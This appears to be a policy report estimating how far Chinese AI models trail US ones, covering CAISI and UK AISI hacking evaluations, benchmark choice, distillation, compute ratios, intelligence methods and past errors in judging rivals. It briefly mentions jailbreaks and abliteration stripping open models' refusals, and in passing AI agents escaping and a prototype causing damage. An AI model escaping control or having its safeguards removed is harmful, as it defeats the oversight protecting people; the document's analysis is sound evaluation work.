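Kimi K2 Thinking matched a three-month-old American model on knowledge and mathematics, but on Cybench it was far behind GPT-5 and no better than DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI described it as only a modest improvement on V3.1 in every domain. That slightly understates the gain on CVE-Bench, where the score rose from 36.7% to 50.5%. CAISI published the whole table, so readers can check the summary against the scores.

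By July 2026 CAISI was reporting lags separately for different abilities. It judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to the six-month-old GPT-5.2, but similar at hacking to the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. The gap was wider on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than V4 Pro, and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

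CAISI changed its tests between the two reports, so the fall in its estimate of the Chinese lag from eight months to six may not mean that Chinese models were catching up. The July suite added ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had scored 46% against GPT-5.5's 79%. Removing a test on which Chinese models did badly could shorten the estimated lag without any model improving. CAISI could settle whether the lag shrank by scoring both models on the benchmarks that the two suites share.

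British testers reached a similar result with a different method. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, a lag of four months, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, a lag of five. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and V4 Pro fell short of a model seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of six to ten months. It treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks a hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspects that open models may look strong on familiar kinds of task but generalise less well. He co-founded Anthropic, so he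 isn't a neutral judge, but the longer lag on longer tasks is consistent with his view.

Kimi K3 was harder to test because Moonshot had not yet released the weights when UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment, so the usual first step was impossible. Its overall hacking score came only from the 41 tasks in ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

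ExploitBench gives partial credit for stages such as crashing a program or reading parts of its memory. The last stage, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker run any program on the target. The American models reached this stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. A model with an independent 7% chance of success on each task would fail all 41 about one time in 20, so Kimi K3 might still succeed occasionally, but the result is not consistent with it matching the American models.

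The results on The Last Ones are less clear. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, close to Opus 4.6's 16, which suggests a lag of about five months. But its one complete attack came only three months after Mythos Preview's first. The three-month figure depends on a single successful attempt, but unlike the average, it shows when someone could first have downloaded a model able to complete the attack at all.

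### Why the estimates differ

The Arena leaderboards and the Artificial Analysis index often appear beside the government figures. For the Arena leaderboards, people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 beat every other model, including Anthropic's Fable 5, on the board for building web pages. On the overall board in mid-2026, Chinese models were in the top five but had not taken and held first place, according to State of AI. The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average of benchmarks that leans towards coding and agent tasks. yaroslavvb used it in *How far behind is open-source AI?* to estimate lags for individual open models.

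| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | V4 Pro and US models | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | V4 Pro; GLM-5.2 | 2.2 months; 3.4 months |
| CAISI, overall | V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, overall and hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | V4 Pro; GLM-5.2 | 5 months; 4 months |
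| UK AISI, simulated network | V4 Pro; GLM-5.2 | More than 7 months; nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open and best closed models | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and US models | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Arena, web pages | Kimi K3 and all others | None |
| Arena, overall | Chinese and US models | In the top five, no lasting first place |

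Estimates of V4 Pro's lag range from two to eight months, although every evaluator in the table tested the same model. Most of this variation comes from the choice of tests. Models improve fastest on tasks that developers can train them for, and the best-known benchmarks are easy to train for. Epoch AI warns that its own estimate may be too low for this reason, as open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks.

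Old tests also make the gap between models look smaller than it is. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on PUMaC 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, so that test is almost no help in judging which is stronger. SemiAnalysis argues that each benchmark suits only the models of its era, and that a single fixed set gives a misleading history. But if evaluators replace the old tests, they can't be sure that the newly measured lag is comparable with the earlier one, as CAISI's two reports show.

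Epoch AI's four-month estimate also depends on a lenient rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples its benchmark data and recalculates the scores. If the open model scores higher than an earlier frontier model in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up. Requiring the open model's best-estimate score to be higher gives a lag of six months. The lenient rule is easier to pass when there is less data on the open model, because its score then varies more between samples.

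Arena ranks models by which answers voters prefer. Voters who want an attractive web page may be excellent judges of one, but very few could tell whether an exploit works. First place on that leaderboard is therefore good evidence of skill at web design and almost no evidence of skill at hacking. Axios went too far when it concluded from the ranking that America's lead was gone.

The figures also go out of date quickly. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that, on data up to 1 September 2026, the best open model was three points behind the leading closed model on the Artificial Analysis index. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put China's performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. By late November Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according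 to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests by then, so some of the apparent widening comes from that change. The article suggests the lag could reach nine months if tighter controls on chips and distillation hold Chinese developers back, but this is a prediction. The closest it comes to a measurement is an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

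### Can CAISI be trusted to mark a rival's work?

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It contrasts CAISI's chart, on which the American and Chinese trend lines move apart, with the Artificial Analysis index, on which the gap had stayed fairly steady. The suspicion is reasonable, given CAISI's mandate to secure American dominance in AI standards. Committing to benchmarks in advance does not remove it, because by 2026 anyone in the field could guess which kinds of test Chinese models would do badly on, and an agency could commit to those.

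CAISI does not appear to suppress results that favor Chinese models, however. It reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Its estimate that GLM-5.2's hacking ability lagged by four months agrees with UK AISI's result on short tasks and is more favorable to the model than UK AISI's result on the simulated network. The two institutes work together, so UK AISI's results are weaker confirmation than a disinterested country's would be, though the institutes used mostly different tasks.

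Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, used METR's time horizons to estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. Its figure also implies that open models are improving faster, with time horizons doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Mozilla has an interest in finding a small gap, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, so readers have as much reason to check its working as CAISI's.

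A more serious objection is that the private tests are secret, so nobody outside CAISI can check whether PortBench contains faulty tasks or happens to suit American models. But if CAISI published the questions, developers could train on them. The objection is slightly weakened by V4 Pro's poor results on tests that outside organisations supplied. Arizona State University's security platform provided the capture-the-flag challenges, and the ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-2. CAISI could go further by retiring a batch of PortBench tasks each year and publishing them with every model's answers.

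A low score on a secret test does not prove that the developer trained on the public ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified but 44% on the secret PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar overall strength, fell by about as much, from 73% to 41%, while the stronger GPT-5.5 fell only from 81% to 78%. The simplest explanation is that PortBench separates strong models from middling ones better than SWE-Bench Verified does, whatever either company trained on.

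Another criticism is that testers know American models well and may fail to get the best performance from unfamiliar ones. For example, Z.ai recommends a particular prompt for mathematics with GLM-5.2, and CAISI's scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. CAISI knew to use the prompt because Z.ai had published it. There may be similar techniques for hacking that Z.ai has kept to itself or never looked for. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from open models, and it says its results are probably slight underestimates.

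If better elicitation raised a model's success rate from 50% to 60%, its odds of success would rise by half, which is worth about 70 points on CAISI's scale. At 54 points a month, that would cut the eight-month lag by a little over a month. Larger token budgets might matter more, but they would also help the American models. When UK AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same American ones.

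Equal token budgets may still be the wrong basis for comparison, because attackers pay in money. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Someone with $85 could give V4 Pro about 70 attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 50%. Nobody has shown that V4 Pro can finish the attack, and 70 failures would alert any competent defender. But for tasks an attacker can repeat unnoticed, such as searching a copy of some software for flaws, a cheap model's score per attempt understates how dangerous it is.

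### Absolute capability

In *Red Lines*, a report for the think tank CNAS, Remler (2026) argues that officials should worry more about what Chinese models can do than about how far they trail American ones. A model that can run a network attack by itself threatens American security whether or not an American model is better at it. He thinks rankings make officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

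The argument is correct for judging danger, because a rival's model can become dangerous while its lag behind the American frontier stays the same. Suppose that a model becomes seriously useful to attackers at 900 points on CAISI's scale, and that a rival at 800 improves by 50 points a month. The rival reaches 900 in two months. If the American frontier improves at the same rate, the lag stays at eight months, and an official who watches only the lag misses the change. Something similar happened in the summer of 2026, when Kimi K3 was well below the American frontier but could occasionally complete The Last Ones by itself.

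The lag is still the better measure for other purposes. A government deciding whether its companies can pause for two months without losing too much ground needs to know how close the competition is. Defenders also need the lag, which UK AISI treats as time to prepare with the best closed systems before equally capable ones become free to download. To plan, they have to combine it with an absolute judgement of what level of ability is dangerous. If that level is Mythos Preview's, a lag of four to seven months from April 2026 puts open models of that strength between August and November, whereas scaling01's forecast suggests March 2027. UK AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. Defenders would be wise to plan for the early date, since preparing too late would do much more harm than preparing too soon.

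Remler also wants the US government to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release, and complains that earlier ones came out weeks or months late. CAISI took 36 days to assess Kimi K2 Thinking and 22 to assess GLM-5.2. The Kimi K3 assessment took seven days, with far fewer tests. A first report within three days would probably have to rely on one or two benchmarks. That is acceptable if the report addresses a narrow question, such as whether the model can complete a known attack at all, and testers estimate the lag later.

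For an open-weight model, an absolute assessment should also assume the safeguards are gone. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. GLM-5.2 did considerably better, refusing most openly malicious hacking requests even with public jailbreaks, but it never refused to develop exploits when the request had no malicious framing. These results only show how the models respond to typed requests. Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain the model, or edit out its tendency to refuse, a technique known as abliteration. They can then run it where no company can monitor them or close their account.

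Running the largest models takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3's weights occupy about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested setup uses 64 or more AI chips. Few novices own that much hardware, so for now governments, companies and well-funded criminals are best able to run a private, unrestricted copy. Others can rent the model from a hosting company, which could refuse or report them if it chose to monitor their use.

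## Estimating what a rival has not released

CAISI could test GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had published the weights. It could not have tested whatever Z.ai was training at the time, or any model the Chinese military had built for its own use. To judge what a rival can do today, officials have to work from indirect evidence such as chip purchases, electricity use, published papers and intercepted messages. They can use this evidence to estimate fairly well how large a rival's effort could be at most, but it seldom reveals a particular system.

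### How far internal models run ahead

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag American ones usually date models by public release, which leaves out time in internal use, such as the six weeks or more that Anthropic used Mythos Preview in-house. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. The article adds two months to Epoch AI's average lag of seven months. The two months are a personal estimate, and there seems to be no systematic measurement of how long laboratories in either country keep models internal before release.

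The correction depends on both sides' habits. If *L* is the lag between released models, *u* is how long American companies hold a model before release and *c* is how long Chinese companies do, then the lag between the best internal models is

*L* + *u* − *c*.

With *L* at seven months and *u* at two, the internal lag is nine months if Chinese companies release at once (*c* = 0), seven if they also wait two months, and five if they wait four. Anyone who adds two months to the American lead is therefore assuming that *c* is close to zero, though outsiders know less about *c* than about *L* or *u*.

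Holding times also give no information about models that are never released. The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was one, and GPT-6.1 Astra will be another as long as OpenAI keeps it shelved.

A state programme might release nothing. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes researchers with ties to the Chinese military who train models on the outputs of stronger ones, for surveillance, public security and cyber operations. The foundation found this work in published papers, which appear one to two years after the experiments. The experiments therefore used the frontier models of 2023 and 2024, and the foundation treats them as a lower bound on current abilities. However, Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China's national AI programmes aim mainly to apply AI in manufacturing, healthcare, education and government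 services. That focus makes a secret state effort to build the world's strongest general model somewhat less likely, though a government would be unlikely to announce such an effort in its industrial policy.

The US government may get a better view of unreleased American models. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. The department would not receive such summaries from China.

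### Chips, power, people and papers

Chips are the most useful thing to count, because training a large model takes a lot of them and few companies make good ones. A complete count would show the most computing power a rival could use, but in practice counts are incomplete. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also covers AI policy, American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese firms buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but they rent most of them in data centres abroad, where a count of chips inside China would miss them. In 2025, for example, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

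Trade figures can help supply the missing information. When Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. This suggests that the permits worked, but smugglers may instead have found another route, and figures for imports from these two countries alone can't show which happened.

The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* recommends examining a company's power consumption, materials and staffing to find out whether it uses export-controlled chips, instead of paying for expensive reverse-engineering of its models. A site's electricity supply limits how many chips it can run. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a 150-megawatt site can run at most 100,000. An observer cannot tell from electricity use whether the chips are training a new model or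 answering customers' questions, and a large cloud company can do both in the same building.

Money is a weaker guide to what a rival has not released. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours. That limits what they can spend themselves, but the state could also fund them. Figures for single projects can be very misleading, because the cost of one training run leaves out the failed runs, salaries and experiments that came before it. After DeepSeek claimed in January 2025 that it had trained a model for $6 million, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

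Staff counts show whether a country has enough people for a serious programme, and China clearly does. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers, judged by papers at a leading conference, are of Chinese origin. The count does not show what those people are building. Papers sometimes do, but companies publish less than they once did. Fist and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture and training data in detail in 2020, and they recommend a return to that norm. Public procurement notices can show what an agency wants and what it will pay, but not whether the supplier delivered anything that works, and an agency can buy its most sensitive systems without a public notice.

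### Traffic and secrets

Anthropic has published figures for the distillation traffic it has detected. In February 2026, it reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, mostly about coding agents and tool use, and over 3.4 million to Moonshot, on subjects including agents, coding and computer vision. According to ChinaTalk, by September Anthropic was accusing Alibaba of 151 million exchanges in three months, aimed at software engineering and long tasks.

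This traffic is good evidence, even before the model is released, of what a developer wants its next model to do, but it is poor evidence of how well the training went. A company that sends few requests might have no interest in copying, or it might have bought the data from someone else. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of resellers who give Chinese users access to Claude through foreign proxies, some of whom also sell the resulting conversations as training data.

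Only intercepted or stolen information could directly show an internal model's test scores. The American government's public claims about Kimi K3 were less direct. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that the White House said Moonshot had trained the model on banned American chips in Thailand and on data illicitly obtained from American laboratories. Officials could have learned this from a customs record, an informant or an intercepted call, each of which can be wrong in a different way. Even if both claims are true, they only describe the chips and data used to train the model, so the joint British and American tests are still better evidence of what it can do.

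### The compute argument

The most ambitious public estimate starts from computing power. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculated that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. The past relationship between compute and capabilities implies an American lead of about 13 months, but the observed lead is about half that. IFP estimates that distillation shortens the Chinese lag by about 6.5 months.

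The formula behind such an estimate is presumably close to

lead in months = *k* × log₂(*R*),

where *R* is the ratio of American to Chinese compute and *k* is how many months each doubling of compute is worth. Sixteen is four doublings, so a 13-month lead makes *k* 3.25 months. On the same scale, 6.5 months is two doublings. Distillation would therefore be worth as much to the Chinese companies as quadrupling their chips, which is also how 80,000 Hours describes it.

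The rows below show how much the formula's result depends on the ratio. Each one keeps *k* at 3.25 and subtracts an observed lag of 6.5 months.

| US compute advantage | Lead it implies | Months left for distillation and everything else to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7.5 months | 1 |
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 3.3 |
| 10 times | 10.8 months | 4.3 |
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 |
| 32 times | 16.3 months | 9.8 |

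If IFP missed half of China's compute, the true ratio is 8 and the unexplained part falls by half. An error that large is quite possible when so much of the compute is smuggled or rented. Other writers use different ratios. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, for example, starts from a tenfold American advantage.

The observed lag is also uncertain. If ChinaTalk is right that unreleased models add two months to the American lead, the true lag is 8.5 months. A 13-month compute lead would then leave only 4.5 months to be explained by the advantages of following the United States. ChinaTalk nevertheless suspects that these advantages are worth somewhat more than 6.5 months to China, because followers benefit from more than distillation. They can buy training data and practice environments a few months later for a fraction of the original price, and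 they hear which research ideas worked. These advantages are real, but if the lag is 8.5 months, they can be worth more than 4.5 months only if compute alone is worth more than 13.

The value of *k* is based on past data, and developers have since changed how they use compute. American firms now use more than half of their compute for techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. It is therefore uncertain whether a doubling of compute still corresponds to 3.25 months.

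A national total is also a poor guide to the size of the largest single training run, which is what matters for a hidden system. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* judged that China, despite a large overall deficit, had enough chips to match the leading American runs of the time, which used around 100,000. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) likewise argues that export controls constrain a whole industry more than any one run. Suppose four American companies have 400 units of compute each and put 10% into their largest run, which gets 40 units. If China has 100 units in total and the government pools half of them for one run, that run gets 50. China would have the larger run with one-sixteenth of the American companies' combined compute. It would still have far less left for experiments on how to train models well, a handicap that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026)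 stresses.

### Is distillation the missing half?

IFP calibrated its figure for distillation against evidence such as DeepSeek's own experiments, rather than simply attributing to distillation whatever compute failed to explain. ChinaTalk calls such evidence useful but scarce. In one experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model. But the small model was much weaker than the one it learned from. A laboratory whose model trails the frontier by only a few months has less to learn from each example, so the experiment may not support a figure of 6.5 months.

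Saif Khan estimates in Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. This is probably not independent confirmation of IFP's figure, because Khan has worked with IFP on its AI research. Anthropic also blames distillation for the narrow gap, along with talent and loopholes in export controls, but it has a commercial interest in stopping distillation.

The sceptics have a decent case. Beren (2026) agrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that data from frontier models gives a new model an efficient start in reasoning, but strongly denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects thinks DeepSeek's recorded use of Claude was too small to have more than a negligible effect on its next model. But that judgement was about the February figures, and the traffic Anthropic reported in September was roughly ten times larger.

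AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Chinese equivalents arrive roughly four to six months after each new American model. Copying could explain such a regular lag, but the compute formula also predicts one if both sides' compute grows at the same rate, because *R* then stays the same. The regularity alone is therefore not proof of copying.

A better test began in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI hid more of their models' reasoning and got better at detecting distillers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers are collecting 90% to 99% less data. If distillation shortens the lag by 6.5 months, as IFP estimates, and the defences keep working, the lag should widen towards 13 months over the next few Chinese releases. A lag that stayed near seven months would count heavily against IFP's estimate. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under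 threat* reports that Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, so any widening will have at least two possible causes. The defences may also be incomplete, because developers can still train on the code a model writes and its tool calls, as ChinaTalk points out.

Either explanation makes it unlikely that a Chinese developer has a secret system well ahead of the American frontier. A developer short of compute would struggle to build one, and a developer that relies on distillation has no stronger model to learn from once it catches up. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly forbade his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models partly for this reason. But a system does not have to be ahead of the frontier to be dangerous. A modest model with specialised training in hacking needs far less compute than a frontier model, so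 a compute estimate does little to rule one out.

### How much silence proves

Officials often have to interpret an absence of evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a hidden system of some particular kind. If the system exists, there is a 40% chance that the analyst would have seen a sign of it by now. If it does not, there is still a 5% chance of a misleading sign. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

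(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14.

All these figures are illustrative. The table varies the chance of a visible sign and keeps the other two numbers fixed.

| Chance that a real system leaves a visible sign | Probability after seeing nothing | Probability after seeing a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 33% |
| 40% | 14% | 67% |
| 90% | 3% | 82% |

Finding no sign of a system is informative only when the system would have been hard to hide. A new site with 100,000 chips needs buildings, power lines and cooling, so a careful search that finds none is real evidence that the site doesn't exist. A public model that a military laboratory has retrained for hacking might need only a few dozen servers in an ordinary building. The top row is more realistic for such a model, and a year without any sign of it should barely change anyone's estimate of whether it exists.

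Finding no sign in several sources lowers the estimate more than finding none in one, if the sources are independent. If three sources each had a 40% chance of showing a sign and none did, the estimate falls from 20% to about 6%. But a rival that decides to conceal a programme will tell its staff not to publish, keep its purchases off public lists and train on its own chips, all at once. The three sources then show nothing for the same reason, and the right estimate is much closer to 14% or even 20%.

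Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* suggested that China's big technology companies had less need to distil than the start-ups because they own so much data. It also inferred from Anthropic's silence that Anthropic had not caught them, reasoning that it would otherwise have called them out already, but allowed that they might be distilling anyway. Anthropic then accused Alibaba, one of the biggest, of more exchanges than it had attributed to all three laboratories combined in February. Its earlier silence was weak evidence because Anthropic might have missed the traffic, or detected it and chosen not to publish.

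### Methods from intelligence work

Intelligence agencies have dealt with hidden programmes for much longer than AI evaluators have, and some of their habits transfer well to judging AI systems. American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, a written standard that separates the likelihood of a claim from the analyst's confidence in the judgement. Confidence reflects how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst could put the chance of a hidden system at 14% with low confidence, meaning that one good new source could change the figure considerably.

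The directive also assigns probabilities to words such as "likely", which means 55% to 80%. Recorded Future (2025), a private intelligence company, wrote that Chinese generative models "likely" trailed American ones by about three to six months. If "likely" has the directive's meaning here, there was a 20% to 45% chance that the lag was outside that range. Most people who repeat such estimates leave out the word "likely".

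Another technique is to list competing explanations and look for evidence that would count against one of them. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Zhipu (also called Z.ai), the company behind the GLM models, has allegedly delayed its releases because it has less access to advanced chips. An analyst should at least consider whether the company is instead holding back a strong model. In this table, the evidence in the first two rows has appeared in news reports, and the evidence in the last two is hypothetical.

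| Evidence | If Zhipu is short of chips | If it is holding back a strong model |
|---|---|---|
| A delayed release | Expected | Expected |
| Spare capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia | Expected, since new rules restrict renting | Possible, if it trains in China |
| Months of heavy power use at a site it controls | Surprising | Expected |
| Researchers leaving for companies with more chips | Expected | Surprising |

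The delay doesn't help to choose between the explanations, even though it is the most noticeable evidence. An analyst with a limited budget should look for the power use or the departures. The method works only if the true explanation is on the list, and Zhipu could also be fixing a fault or waiting for a commercially better time to release the model.

Analysts also list the assumptions behind a judgement and work out what follows if each is false. Doing this for IFP's estimate gives something like the table of compute ratios above. It would also reveal the unstated assumption that Chinese companies will not pool their chips. Any reassurance about a secret programme depends partly on that assumption.

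Deliberate deception is harder to handle because it is designed to pass the usual checks. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which smugglers peeled Nvidia's labels off top AI chips and replaced them with those of a made-up brand. A developer that used banned chips also has a reason to understate how many it had. One useful test is how much each piece of evidence would have cost to fake. A false press statement costs nothing, while running a large site at full power for months to look busy would be very expensive. Hiding real power use inside a normal cloud business, however, might be quite cheap.

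### The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment

The best-known official American judgement is the intelligence community's Annual Threat Assessment, which the Director of National Intelligence published on 18 March 2026. It treats AI and quantum computing as central to national security and China as the most prominent competitor, according to Kozlowskyj's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026). Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) calls AI a major subtheme of the assessment, which covers AI's use in combat and its importance for economic competition but not disinformation. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the assessment understates cyber risks and continues a habit of underestimating America's adversaries.

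Naming China as the leading competitor gives officials a reason to pay attention, but they cannot learn from it what an unreleased Chinese system could do to a hospital network. The assessment also went out of date quickly, because it came out before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and four months before Moonshot released Kimi K3. Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones, and an annual document can go out of date before China matches the models it was based on. Classified assessments may well be more specific and more frequent.

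### How Chinese analysts see American systems

Little is public about how China's government or intelligence services judge American AI. Most of what outsiders know comes from company leaders and academics, whose views of Chinese progress have tended to be less favorable than those in American headlines. In January 2026, TheWhiteBox's *US China War Guide for 2026 Part Two* quoted Tang Jie of Zhipu as saying that the gap with American AI might be widening. It also quoted the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, who put the chance of China taking the lead at 20% or less. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in July 2024 that without more originality China would "forever be a follower", according to AI Under Heaven.

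Chinese AI developers who say they are falling behind know their own unreleased models, so their pessimism is evidence against a large hidden Chinese lead. The evidence is modest because a company that says it is behind can ask Beijing for more chips and money, and gives Washington less reason to tighten export controls. These developers may also know nothing about a military programme.

Some Chinese academic work examines American motives more than American capabilities. A governance centre at Fudan University interprets Washington's campaign against distillation as an attempt to ensure that access to frontier AI and the competition around it stay in line with American interests.

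Chinese analysts can estimate American AI capabilities more easily than American analysts can estimate Chinese ones. Anyone can read Anthropic's risk reports, METR's account of the internal models at four American companies, and OpenAI's description of how its own agents escaped. Chinese analysts still have to guess what those documents leave out and how long American companies will hold their next models before release.

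## Correcting for past errors in judging rivals

An official with an estimate of a rival's hidden capability must decide whether to adjust it for past mistakes. Governments have both underestimated rivals and badly overestimated them. American analysts made both mistakes about the Soviet Union within about a dozen years, and did the same with Iraq. The article in The National Interest holds that Washington keeps underestimating its adversaries, but because the errors have gone both ways, officials can't correct for them simply by assuming a rival is further along than analysts say.

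### Seven estimates and what was true

| Case | Estimate | Truth | Main cause | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, to 1944 | Possibly ahead of the Allies | A small project, nowhere near a bomb | Respect for German physics, almost no information | Too high |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 | August 1949 | Faith in old uranium surveys and export controls | Too low |
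| Soviet heavy bombers, 1955–57 | 700 to 800 | About 200, including tankers | Guesses about what Moscow would want | Too high |
| Soviet long-range missiles, 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | Four | Worst-case assumptions after Sputnik | Too high |
| Soviet biological weapons, to 1989 | A violation of uncertain size | Tens of thousands of staff | Secrecy, ambiguous research, little attention | Too low |
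| Iraqi nuclear programme, 1990 | No weapon until the late 1990s | Much closer than that | Analysts saw no coordinated programme | Too low |
| Iraqi nuclear programme, 2002 | Restarted, weapon possible within the decade | Not restarted after 1991 | A presumption of concealment | Too high |

US analysts' estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb became less accurate as they worked on it. In October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 the most probable date, and the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* called mid-1950 only "remotely possible". The Soviets tested a bomb on 29 August 1949.

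The analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which showed little good uranium ore in the Soviet Union, and on export controls that were supposed to keep foreign ore and equipment out. They also had strong evidence that the Soviet Union was not short of uranium. A chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany was shipping 30 tons of purified calcium a month to the Soviet Union, when the United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible non-nuclear use, and 30 tons was enough to produce perhaps 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts saw that the known uranium reserves could not support production on that scale, but they trusted the reserve figure over the calcium evidence. They did not know that the Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals.

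They also explained away signs of a finished plutonium plant. A July 1949 estimate in the National Security Archive suggests that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to put through it, as the Americans had done during the war. *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (Burr, 2009) reports that three weeks after the test, analysts were still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. The CIA's director later told Congress that the error was only a "few months". That is true only when counting from mid-1950, a date his own analysts had thought barely possible.

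Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme but did not know how large it was. DIA's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a Pentagon intelligence report from the 1980s, accused the Soviets of going far beyond what the 1972 treaty allowed. The full scale became clear only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, estimates that the programme employed 50,000 or more people in nominally civilian institutes and about 15,000 in military ones. He blames Western governments for closing the intelligence desks that covered biological weapons and assuming that only nuclear weapons mattered.

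*Under the Microscope* (Zabrocka, 2013), a student thesis based on declassified documents, puts more weight on the close similarity between research on defences against a disease and research on using it as a weapon. Extra staff might not have solved that problem. The programme's employees also often had an official cover story. At one institute, only 30 of 4,200 staff had clearance to know that the work was offensive, according to slides from CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland.

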